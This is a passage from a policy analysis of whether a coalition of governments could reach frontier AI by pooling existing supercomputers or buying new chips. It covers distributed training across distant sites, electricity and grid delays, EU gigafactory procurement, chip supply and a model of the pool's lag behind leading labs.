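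JUPITER is by far the largest single machine. It ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to TOP500's *JUPITER Booster*, but that ranking tests 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for physical simulation but hardly at all for training language models. JUPITER consumes 15.8 megawatts, according to the same page, whereas Amazon's Project Rainier can draw more than 600 megawatts. Even a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is more than all the machines in the table combined.

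JUPITER was also built for other purposes. Its first users included 18 German teams and 15 from elsewhere in Europe, according to NVIDIA. In one of its best-known runs, a climate simulation used 20,480 chips, nearly the whole machine, to model about 146 days in 24 hours (NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*). A long training run would displace such work until it finished.

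The four funders of France's Alice Recoque supercomputer would all have a say in giving it to a new project. The EU's supercomputing body is paying half of the 354.8 million euro purchase and maintenance contract, and France, the Netherlands and Greece are paying the other half, according to EuroHPC JU (2025). The funders have also promised access to scientists, companies and public bodies across Europe. The Blueprint expected the machine in 2026, but by July of that year GENCI (2026), the French agency that manages the project, expected it in 2027.

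### How long a run would take

The formula from the first section gives the following training times at 40 percent utilisation. The first column of results is for Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The second is for all of OpenAI's final runs in 2026, estimated above at 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Chips, in H100-equivalents | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 (JUPITER) | 610 days | 2,070 days |
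| 37,000 (core pool's public machines) | 395 days | 1,340 days |
| 79,000 (the Blueprint's count) | 185 days | 630 days |
| 100,000 (slightly more than the wide pool's public machines) | 146 days | 500 days |

The larger figure is the best recent estimate, but it is indirect and probably exceeds the compute used in OpenAI's largest single run. But if training compute has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, a leading run in mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and every time in the last column would be almost 50% longer.

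The Blueprint's claim looks reasonable on the first column alone. A six-month run is long but not absurd, and it would train a model with as much compute as the largest known run of 2025. The second column is much less encouraging, because a 630-day run that began in December 2026 would finish in the summer of 2028, with chips and methods that were by then two years old.

The figures in both columns also depend on the chips working as if they were in one building. JUPITER's chips are in one building, but those in the other three rows are not, and most of the difficulty would be in getting them to work together as if they were.

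### Why distance slows training

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, every group of chips runs its own copy of the model on a different batch of text. Each group then calculates the gradient, a list of numbers describing how to change every parameter to improve the model's predictions. The groups average their gradients and apply the same change to every copy, so all copies are identical when the next step begins.

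Every group of chips has to wait for the average. A frontier model is also too large for one chip, so the chips within a group each hold part of it and exchange intermediate results many times during each step. These exchanges need extremely fast connections, which makes running them between cities impractical.

Supercomputer designers therefore spend a great deal on the internal network. JUPITER's has 51,000 links and 867 switches, according to a presentation in RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025). Each group of four chips has four network adapters (Lockwood) that each run at 200 gigabits per second, so every chip has its own connection. A good research link between two countries might carry 100 to 400 gigabits per second for an entire site, so thousands of chips would have to share the capacity that JUPITER gives to one or two.

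As a rough example, suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each training step processes 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models read. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one step needs 3 × 10^20 operations, which 79,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation finish in about 10 seconds. The gradient, at two bytes per parameter, is 2 terabytes, and a site needs 160 seconds to send it over a link of 100 gigabits per second. The chips would sit idle for 160 seconds after every 10 seconds of work, so the 185-day run would take about nine years.

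A link four times as fast would cut the wait to 40 seconds, but the chips would still be idle most of the time. Engineers can overlap some of the sending with the computing, but not when the sending takes several times longer than the computing.

Differences between the machines make the problem worse. If every site must finish before any can continue, the whole pool runs at the speed of the slowest. The pool's machines range from Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, to its B200, and the AMD chips in Finland need different software from Nvidia's. Failures add to the delays. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 chips in one place, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

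### Synchronising less often

The most promising solution is to let each site work alone for longer. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave each site a complete copy of the model and let it take about 500 ordinary steps on its own data. Only then did the sites compare results. If θ is the set of parameters they all started from and θ₁ to θₖ are the versions at the k sites afterwards, the shared update is the average change:

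Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)] ÷ k

A second optimiser, which keeps some momentum from earlier rounds, uses Δ to produce the next shared starting point. With eight sites, the method matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, but the models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters.

In the trillion-parameter example, synchronising every 100 steps would mean about 16 minutes of work followed by less than 3 minutes of waiting. The chips would be busy 86 percent of the time, and the run would take 216 days instead of nine years. Synchronising every 500 steps would keep them busy 97 percent of the time. Later versions reduce the traffic further by sending different parts of the model at different times, sending only the largest changes, or rounding the numbers to a few bits.

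The copies drift apart while they train separately. Their average may be worse than one model that saw all the data in order, so the pool could make less progress even while its chips are busy. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025) found that this penalty shrinks as models grow, and tested the prediction on models of up to 10 billion parameters. That is encouraging for a pool, but a frontier model may be a hundred times larger.

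The largest actual runs have grown quickly from a small base. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The run used up to 14 machines on three continents, each with eight H100s. The chips were busy 83 percent of the time when the machines were spread around the world and 96 percent when they were all in the United States.

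*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the ordinary internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Around 20 participants contributed at a time, each with eight B200 GPUs, and exchanging updates took only about 6 percent of their time. The model performed about as well as some older models trained in one place with similar compute. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, also from 2026, lets sites continue training when others fail or fall behind. Google DeepMind used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

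Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, and Grok 4 took roughly a thousand times as much. The main objection to distant training is now scale rather than lost chip time. Nobody has published a run of this kind anywhere near frontier scale, where small losses in learning could be expensive and an error might take weeks to discover.

Companies also train single models across several sites by linking them with fast networks. Google trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data centre in 2023, and its own network between the buildings was fast enough for the usual synchronisation at every step. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much as Covenant-72B. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), it also judged that a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over about two dozen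 sites if it built a dedicated fibre network. So distance alone does not rule out a frontier run. A pool could buy such connections too, but it lacks Google's large sites, similar chips and single management.

### The Franco-British precedent

Abecassis and colleagues support their case with a collaboration on federated learning between GENCI and the University of Bristol, which hosts Isambard-AI. In federated learning, each site trains on its own data and shares only changes to the model, much as in DiLoCo. They write that the work "shows that it is already possible" for countries to pool compute without centralising sensitive data. An essay on the same proposal, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, says more cautiously that the collaboration "will focus on" these techniques.

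The second description is more convincing. Federated learning solves a political problem by letting a hospital or ministry contribute to a model without sending its records abroad. But most of the data for a frontier model is public text that every site can copy. A joint run lacks proof that large, different machines can train one very large model efficiently, and a research agreement between two institutions does not provide that proof. The agreement does give the pool engineers with relevant experience and two governments that have agreed to cooperate, which would be useful if someone funded a larger test.

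### What the machines are good for

The existing machines are most useful individually. Switzerland's universities trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on up to 4,096 of the chips in the Alps supercomputer. The run used 15 trillion tokens and took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, JUPITER could repeat it in about eight days, and could repeat the Llama 3 405B run in about 46 days. A coalition could therefore produce a respectable model without splitting the training across distant sites, if Germany dedicated JUPITER, its largest supercomputer, to the run for a month and a half.

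The other sites could meanwhile do work that needs little communication, which is a better use of scattered machines than using them all for one training run. Abecassis and colleagues suggest specialised fine-tuning and inference, and small experiments or generating artificial training data would suit these sites equally well. Reinforcement learning also fits, because a model's attempts at a task can run anywhere before one site collects the results. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, this way in 2025.

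For a Grok 4-scale run, the governments of the wide pool would have to clear nearly all their public machines for about half a year, and engineers would have to make training across distant sites work at about a thousand times the scale of Covenant-72B. I would not rule it out technically, but it would produce only one model, with the training compute of a mid-2025 frontier model, and leave almost no machines for experiments. Even the full 94,000 H100-equivalents are only about a tenth of what OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025, and about 3 percent of what it will probably use a year later.

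Buying new chips would help more than coordinating existing computers better. The smallest test budget would buy about 0.3 gigawatts, or 360,000 H100-equivalents, nearly four times the power of all the machines in the table. A coalition could put the chips on one site with a proper network, without displacing climate scientists from existing machines. The Blueprint's case for sufficient compute therefore depends mainly on its "planned" and "within-reach" capacity, especially the EU's gigafactories, and hardly at all on the computers governments already have.

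## Electricity, chips and construction time

New chips need electricity, a building with a grid connection and a supplier that is allowed to sell them. The pools already generate enough electricity for the largest test budget, but they have few sites ready to receive it, and preparing one usually takes two to four years. A coalition that agreed in January 2027 could finish its first model on its own chips in early 2030 if everything went quickly, or in late 2032 at a more typical pace.

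### Electricity over a year

One gigawatt (GW) used continuously for a year is 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). In the central case, the three test budgets would pay for 0.3, 1.2 and 6 GW of data centres, which would use at most 2.6, 10.5 and 53 TWh a year. The largest would use one and a half times as much electricity as Greater London did in 2024. The table compares the electricity use of the two larger fleets with rounded national totals for 2024.

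| Country | Generation, TWh | Net exports, TWh | 1.2 GW, share of generation | 6 GW, share of generation | Main spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 540 | 89 | 2% | 10% | Reactors that cut output when demand is low |
| Nordic countries | 440 | 45 | 2% | 12% | Hydropower and wind, mostly in the north |
| Canada | 610 | 10–50, depending on rainfall | 2% | 9% | Hydropower in wet years |
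| Spain | 260 | 10 | 4% | 20% | Midday solar, and gas plants that seldom run |
| Australia | 280 | none | 4% | 19% | Midday solar |
| Japan | 1,000 | none | 1% | 5% | Reactors idle since the Fukushima accident of 2011 |
| South Korea | 600 | none | 2% | 9% | East-coast plants behind congested power lines |

The smallest fleet would use about 1 percent of Spain's electricity generation and a smaller share in each of the other countries. Any of these countries could power the mid-sized fleet. The largest would be a heavy burden for Spain or Australia alone, but France could run it on about 60 percent of its net electricity exports.

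However, France sells most of those exports to Germany, Italy, Belgium, Switzerland and Britain. All are members of the wide pool and would have to burn more gas or coal if France kept the electricity, so total generation is a better measure for the coalition as a whole. The core pool produces about 3,600 TWh a year, so 6 GW would add roughly 1.5 percent to demand. EU countries used less electricity in 2024 than in 2021, before the energy crisis, and could manage an increase of that size. Cooling and other overheads would raise all these demand figures by up to 30 percent if the gigawatts refer only to computing equipment.

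Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, puts the continent's AI data centre capacity at about 2 GW by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031, with France hosting 37 percent. The forecast relies on announced projects, some of which will never be built. A 6 GW coalition programme would equal almost a third of that growth, so it would compete with private developers for sites, engineers and equipment unless it took over some of their projects.

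### Firm power at a site

Supplying one site with electricity at every hour, including a windless evening in January, is harder than generating enough over a year. This constant supply, called firm power, requires plants that can run at such times and lines that can carry their output to the site. Spain and Australia have far more electricity at noon than after sunset, so a data centre there would need batteries or gas plants for the night.

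South Korea has power plants on its east coast, but most of its demand is around Seoul, and the transmission line meant to connect them is eight years behind its original completion date of 2019. More than half of the country's grid upgrades have fallen behind schedule in recent years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

The reported wait to connect a new data centre to the grid is up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany, five to seven in Britain, more than five around Tokyo, three to five in Spain, less than three in Italy and more than two in Queensland, Australia. Most of these figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Many applications in these queues are speculative, because developers apply for several sites and build on one. Industry insiders report that two thirds of requests disappear when the applicant has to pay. A government could therefore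 shorten the wait for serious projects by charging for a place in the queue, without building new power lines.

Some sites already have strong grid connections. Europe 2031 notes that Germany and Poland have former industrial areas with gigawatt-scale connections, and France has identified four locations near power stations where it promises almost immediate connection. American companies also want such sites. EconoTimes' *Amazon Leads Bids for Teesside Site* (2026) reports that Amazon is the favourite to develop the former Redcar steelworks at Teesside in England, and that Google and OpenAI have also bid for it. Even there, 1.4 GW will not be available until 2029 and 3.2 GW not until 2032.

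A joint laboratory could offer to use less power when demand peaks in return for an earlier grid connection. Grid operators plan for the few hours of highest demand and have spare capacity the rest of the time. The IEA estimates that the United States and the EU could accommodate about 110 GW of new data centres if these reduced their consumption for 1 percent of the year, or about 88 hours. A laboratory that mostly trains models could do this by saving its progress, pausing and resuming later, whereas a cloud company cannot easily interrupt service to its customers. Leaving chips idle for 1 percent of the year would cost the laboratory much less than waiting another year for a connection.

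### The Carnegie model of construction time

The best comparison of building times comes from a financial model published in June 2026 by Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. It covers a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries: the five in the table below, plus Australia, Canada, Finland, France and India. "Time to power" is the time from project approval, when the developer has its main permits and a source of electricity, until the first chips are running.

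| Country | Time to power, months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

Estimates for most of the ten countries fall between two and three years. Each estimate averages one scenario in which the developer waits for a grid connection and another in which it generates its own power with small gas turbines or engines until the connection is ready. For the United States, these scenarios take 30 and 18 months respectively.

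The American figures are based on 20 projects from Epoch AI's database. Projects with on-site power took an average of 13 months, and those on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues added five months to each figure because queues have grown since the earliest projects and the database may over-represent unusually fast ones. They had far fewer examples from other countries, and their estimate of 39 months for a grid-connected site in India depends mainly on two projects by one company. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe their confidence as moderate to high for the United States and moderate to low elsewhere, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact number of months.

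The model's timeline also leaves out the site search, early planning and first land permits. Companies rarely disclose these steps and often buy sites from specialist developers that have already completed them. The timeline ends when the first chips are operating, and the model assumes that reaching the full 100 megawatts takes another year. A complete German data centre would therefore take four and a half years from approval, plus the unmeasured time before that.

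Sites of the size a coalition needs could take more or less time to build than smaller ones. Data centres first reached 100 megawatts in mid-2024, and by March 2026 the largest cluster in Epoch AI's database drew about a gigawatt. Costs rise roughly in proportion to size, but the time needed to connect to the grid may not, because a gigawatt site is more likely to need new transmission lines and custom-made transformers. In North America, large transformers now take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes up to five. A 720-megawatt project in Northumberland, England, is expected to open in 2030 and reach full size in 2036.

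Governments give large projects priority and developers open them in stages, so the first stage of a gigawatt campus can start operating as early as a small data centre. Most of the extra time a large campus needs comes after that first stage opens. Epoch AI expects the first 1.4 GW phase of the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates to take about two and a half years.

### The cost of a year's delay

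According to the model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $543 million, or about 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. The delay is expensive because the owner earns nothing while some of its capital is already tied up. Doubling the price of electricity costs less, at $441 million, because electricity takes less than 5 percent of revenue under the model's assumptions.

The comparison between doubling the electricity price and a year's delay depends on local power prices and chip rents. British industrial electricity costs about three times as much as American, so doubling its price would cost roughly $1.3 billion, more than twice as much as a year's delay. Lower chip rents would reduce the cost of the delay but not the power bill. The model also overstates the cost of short delays because it counts money by the calendar year.

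A public laboratory with no customers loses research time, not revenue, when a site opens late, and its competitors keep improving in the meantime. Speed therefore matters more to the coalition than to a commercial landlord, and cheap electricity matters less. A site in Finland that opens in two years is probably worth more than a cheaper one in a country where the grid connection takes five.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that an extra year's delay would move the United States from second to fifth in a ranking of countries by the value of a data centre, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada. Two members of the core pool are therefore already close to the leaders. Finland ranks high partly because of its cool climate, but also because it processes permits in parallel and has plenty of wind power.

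### Abilene and the gigafactories

The first Nvidia chips arrived at OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, in June 2025. The developer brought the first phase, with 147 megawatts of power, into operation 13 months after the project began, according to Epoch AI data cited in a Carnegie report. The report elsewhere gives 16 months from the start of construction, based on the same source, so the timing is uncertain by about three months. Texas had approved ten gas turbines for the site within eleven days of the application. By December 2025, the site was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity.

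Abilene was built quickly even by American standards, but it was not unique. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months, partly because the state considered the construction and air-quality permits at the same time.

Also in June 2025, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its AI gigafactories. A year later, nobody had started to build one. The formal call for bids, with a deadline of 12 November, opened on 30 July 2026, more than 17 months after the Commission announced the programme. By late October no bids had arrived, and the deadline was extended to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline means little, because companies usually submit at the last moment.

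The next extension is more worrying because it came from governments. On 5 November, the EU's supercomputing body moved the deadline for the programme's four medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their share. It kept the 3 December deadline for the three large sites but told every consortium to resubmit its documents for technical reasons, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Companies are still interested. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton announced a joint bid in mid-November.

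The original plan was to choose the winners by early 2027, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) gives winners up to 18 months from signing the contract to start operating. If the large sites sign in mid-2027, their first chips could be running by the end of 2028, almost four years after the announcement. The medium-sized sites would probably follow in 2029.

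These first stages are small. A large site must open with at least 40,000 H100-equivalents and a medium-sized one with at least 25,000, which makes 220,000 across all seven sites. At 40 percent utilisation, 40,000 H100-equivalents would need a year to repeat Grok 4's training run. In the second stage, the minimum rises to 100,000 for large sites and 75,000 for medium-sized ones. The total is then 600,000, two thirds of the computing power OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025. Consortia may build more than the minimum, but they get no extra public money for it.

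The second stage also depends on money that the EU does not yet have. It has firmly committed only about 1 billion euros, which member states must at least match, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). So only about 2 billion of the planned 10 billion euros in public money is secure, and the rest must come largely from the next EU budget, which starts in 2028. Once the money is available, the consortia have up to twelve months to expand.

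A joint project would also have limited rights over the machines. The public authorities pay for computing time over five years rather than buying the data centres, and the EU's share may not exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. The consortium must make its best effort to provide one undivided block of chips for an exceptionally heavy job, such as training a large model, but it schedules that job alongside its commercial customers' work. These terms would suit a national laboratory that trains one model a year, but they are a poor basis for a research programme that needs most of a site all the time.

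Most of the time spent on the European gigafactories so far has gone into deciding who should build them, with what money and under what rules. The Carnegie model does not measure this stage, and the contrast with Abilene therefore does not prove that Europeans build slowly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Mistral, the French AI company, invested billions in data centres in Sweden and France in early 2026 while the Commission was still preparing its call. A coalition could move much faster than the gigafactories if it chose its sites itself instead of running a competition, though governments would then have to agree on who gets the investment.

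### Generating electricity on site

Developers who cannot wait for a grid connection generate their own power on site. In the United States, this can cut the time to first operation by a year or more. SpaceXAI's Colossus site in Tennessee used about 460 megawatts of gas turbines at its peak, and cut back after getting a 150-megawatt grid connection. It ran some of the turbines before it had formal air permits, which few European governments would tolerate.

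Most operators treat on-site generation as a temporary measure until they can connect to the grid. It usually costs more than grid power, because the owner has to install spare machines and often batteries to keep the chips running when a turbine fails. It also produces carbon dioxide and local air pollution. Europe and Japan import most of their gas, so relying on gas turbines there would make the project dependent on another foreign supply. In the Carnegie model these drawbacks are manageable, and fuel costs matter little, since doubling the price of gas lowers the value of a 100-megawatt American site by only $20 million.

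Getting the turbines is a bigger problem. Turbines of about 50 megawatts or more take two to three years or longer to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, but their supply is tightening too. Fuel cells take three to four months to arrive and pollute less, but cost considerably more. Solar panels with batteries could work in Spain and Australia, but they need a lot of land.

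On-site power works well for a few hundred megawatts, so it could supply the entire fleet under the smallest test budget. Under the middle budget, it could power the first stage while the grid operator builds a connection. Few contractors have built such systems at gigawatt scale, so the largest budget would need several sites and mostly grid power. Leicht recommends this mix, and would choose some host countries because they can start quickly and others because they have room for large fleets. He names renewable power in Australia, Scandinavia and Iberia, nuclear power in France and Finland, and industrial zones in Germany that have lost their factories.

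Spreading chips across several sites does little harm to training as long as one site is big enough for the final run. A site of about 0.4 GW could take 146 days or less to complete a run that used as much compute as all of OpenAI's final runs in 2026 combined.

A crisis can shorten these schedules. Leicht cites Germany, which is notorious for slow infrastructure but built liquefied natural gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 gas shock. Parliament passed a special law that cut environmental reviews and limited legal challenges. The example is encouraging about permits but less so about equipment, because the first terminals were leased ships moored at jetties. A government cannot legally compel a transformer factory to deliver two years early, but it could buy other customers' places in the manufacturer's queue or lease existing turbines, as Germany leased the ships.

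### Chip supply

The world can produce enough chips for the coalition, but other buyers want them too. Europe 2031 estimates that global AI computing capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. Six gigawatts would be less than 2 percent of that increase, and 1.2 GW less than half a percent.

Growth in computing capacity is slowing because chip factories are near their limits. The main constraint is the supply of EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. Europe 2031 assumes there will be about 700 of these machines by 2031. If half their capacity went into AI chips, they could produce 390 to 430 GW of computing between 2026 and 2031, only slightly more than the forecast requires. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the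 step that joins memory and processors, also limit production. Annual growth has already fallen from a factor of 3.4 to about 2.2, and Europe 2031 expects it to fall to 1.25 by 2031.

Chip factories are running near full capacity, so every chip the coalition gets is one that another buyer does not. The larger buyers order far ahead. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put orders for Blackwell and Rubin chips at about $500 billion for 2025 and 2026 together. Under the largest test budget, the coalition would spend roughly $200 billion on computing equipment over four years, making it an important customer but not one that could get chips ahead of Microsoft or Google. The middle budget's $40 billion would give it much less influence.

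Chip delivery times vary with the market. When Nvidia launched Blackwell in late 2024, analysts reported that it had sold the next twelve months of production, so a new customer had to wait at least a year. That wait need not delay a coalition that orders its chips when it approves a site, because the building will take longer and chips normally arrive at the end of construction. The risk is that the coalition commits to a fixed delivery date and the power connection is late, which would leave billions of dollars of chips losing value in a warehouse. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect this problem to grow as buyers sign longer contracts with chip designers.

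The plan depends on the United States permitting the sale of chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, sell nearly all suitable chips outside China, so Washington could block the sale with the same kind of export controls that shut down Fable 5. The Commission has signed letters of intent on hardware supply with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, but these letters do not bind the US government. Leicht hopes that Nvidia would lobby for the coalition because it wants more customers. If that failed, he would have the coalition threaten to withhold EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. He admits that this is highly risky. Withholding the machines would also hurt the coalition, which needs the chips they are used to make. Because the project needs American permission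 to start, it would not yet be independent of the United States.

### From political agreement to first model

The table sets out two possible schedules for a coalition whose governments agree in January 2027.

| Step | Fast case | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Company founded, money committed, first site approved | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| First model trained on rented chips | January 2029 | July 2030 |
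| First of the coalition's own chips running | January 2029 | January 2031 |
| About 0.4 GW running at one site | July 2029 | January 2032 |
| First model trained on the coalition's own chips | January 2030 | October 2032 |

The fast case allows six months for political approval, which would require an emergency law and a site that already has its land permits. The next 18 months follow Carnegie's estimate for an American project with on-site power. The site reaches 0.4 GW six months later, two years after approval, which is still slower than Amazon in Indiana. The last six months cover a 146-day training run and the testing that follows.

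In the typical case, the politics takes 18 months and construction takes 30, the midpoint of the two to three years that most countries need. The fleet then needs a year to grow, and training and testing take nine months. The 48 months from agreement to first chips are close to what the gigafactories will need if their large sites open at the end of 2028. Europe 2031 similarly projects that, even in an optimistic scenario, most of any extra capacity Europe decided on in 2026 would open in 2030 or 2031.

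Leicht guesses that the project might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch. He expects a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first clusters starting up. In the fast case, the laboratory could just meet his two-year estimate if it rented chips. If it used its own chips, the coalition would need three years from the political agreement, or two and a half from the founding of the company. At the typical pace, it would need three and a half years from the agreement even with rented chips.

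Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 23 months later it released Grok 3, which was among the best models of its time. It installed its first 100,000 chips in an empty factory in about four months. xAI's example shows that a new laboratory can learn to train frontier models in two years. But xAI had one owner, who could raise billions of dollars without parliamentary approval. It also worked in a country that was unusually permissive about gas turbines, and had no trouble with export licences. A coalition of 29 governments would have to match xAI's speed while negotiating over sites, money and votes.

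Renting is therefore essential to Leicht's schedule. He allows for about a year's rent on a gigawatt, which would use up the smallest test budget and a quarter of the middle one before the coalition bought any chips. Most of the available capacity belongs to American companies, so the project would depend most on the United States at the beginning, when it had no capacity of its own.

The typical schedule also conflicts with the four-year budgets, because the coalition's first chips would start running in January 2031, just as the budgets ended. The coalition would have to postpone most of its spending or rent for all four years at nearly twice the cost of owning. Either way, its first model would have to compete with the frontier of the early 2030s rather than the one its governments had in mind when they signed.

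## Whether a pool could catch a frontier that keeps moving

The coalition's first model trained on its own chips would appear between early 2030 and late 2032. By then the leaders will have added computing power for another three to six years, so matching their 2026 fleets would not be enough.

### A pursuit model

Suppose the leader's compute multiplies by g every year and the pool always has a fraction r of it. The pool's lag is the time since the leader had as much compute as the pool has now. Going back L years divides the leader's compute by g^L, so g^L must equal 1/r. Hence:

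lag in years = ln(1/r) ÷ ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. At g = 5, a pool with a quarter of the leader's compute lags by 1.386 ÷ 1.609 = 0.86 years, or about 10 months. If the frontier only doubles each year, the same quarter means a lag of two years.

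For the same ratio of compute, a slower-growing leader is further ahead in time. A leader that has four times the pool's compute and doubles its own each year passed the pool's present level two years ago. A shrinking lag is therefore not always good news for the pool, since it can also mean that the leader has sped up.

| Pool's share of the leader's compute | Lag at g = 2 | Lag at g = 3.3 | Lag at g = 5 |
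|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| One quarter | 24 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| One tenth | 40 months | 23 months | 17 months |
| One thirtieth | 59 months | 34 months | 25 months |

These are lags in compute, and the lag in capability may be shorter or longer. The model also assumes that the pool keeps its share, which is expensive. To stay at a quarter of frontier compute while the frontier grows fivefold a year, the pool must also increase its compute fivefold a year.

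### What happens to a flat budget

Government programmes usually have fixed budgets. Cottier and colleagues found that spending on training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. If the leader's spending grows at that rate, a pool that starts level and spends the same amount each year will be spending one thirty-third as much as the leader after four years (2.4^4 ≈ 33). At g = 5, the pool's lag grows by ln(2.4) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 0.54 years, or about six and a half months, every year, reaching 26 months after four years.

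This calculation favors the pool. Compute grows 5 times a year while spending grows 2.4 times, so each dollar buys about twice as much compute every year, and the calculation assumes the pool gets all of that gain. It also relies on data that end before 2025.

Newer rates make the result worse. With Epoch AI's more recent estimate that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, the flat budget falls to 1/150 of the leader's after four years, and the lag grows by more than nine months a year. OpenAI's spending on research compute probably rises from $8 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026, a factor of 3.1, and its research fleet from 0.9 million to about 3 million H100-equivalents, a factor of 3.3. At those rates, a flat budget would fall more than 11 months further behind each year. The 2026 figures are projections, but they are consistent with that year's rise in chip rental prices, which left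 each dollar buying little more compute than before.

If a pool's compute does not grow, its lag behind the frontier increases by twelve months every year, whatever the value of g. Buying chips partly offsets this, because chips bought in the first year still work in the fourth. With equal purchases every year, the fleet doubles in the second year and grows by half in the third. Its growth rate keeps falling, and the fleet stops growing once the whole budget goes on replacing old chips.

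### Which growth rate to use

The largest training runs have not always produced the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) calculated that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of at most 1.6 times a year, while the largest runs grew fivefold over the whole period.

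Developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models. Until about September 2024, they typically used a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then new methods for training models to reason made tripling the post-training budget as useful as tripling the pre-training budget. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training.

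OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose that year because the new methods needed many experiments, so the frontier had not become cheap for a rival to reach. The size of the research fleet is therefore a better guide to what a competitor has to match than the size of a final run, and the best current value of g for the fleet is 3.3. Epoch AI also expected the gains from smaller runs to end within about a year, after which developers would return to larger ones.

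### What could slow the frontier

Frontier training compute probably cannot keep growing 5 times a year until 2030. If a leading run used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in mid-2026, four more years at that rate would bring it to 1.6 × 10^30. At 40 percent utilisation, a 146-day run of that size would need about 310 million H100-equivalents, or 260 gigawatts of GB200 chips. Extending the run to nine months would reduce the power needed to about 140 gigawatts, and more efficient chips would reduce it further. But Europe 2031 expects the world to have about 370 gigawatts of AI computing by 2031, and one company is unlikely to get a third of that for a single model.

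Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) ran into the same limit and lowered its first scenarios, which implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030. In the final version, the hardware for the largest training cluster in 2030 costs $200 billion if past trends continue, $1 trillion if investors expect widespread automation, and $30 billion if progress disappoints them. Growth in investment then falls to 20 or 30 percent a year as power and chips run short. The $30 billion scenario is already out of date, since the equipment in Colossus 2 had cost roughly $37 billion by November 2026.

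Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in training compute, but their length is approaching a limit. Epoch AI finds that the duration of frontier runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. The longer a run lasts, the older its chips and methods are when it ends, and at some point the developer would do better to start later with newer ones. Epoch AI estimates that this point is about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else makes up the difference, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but they would then reach the supply limit sooner.

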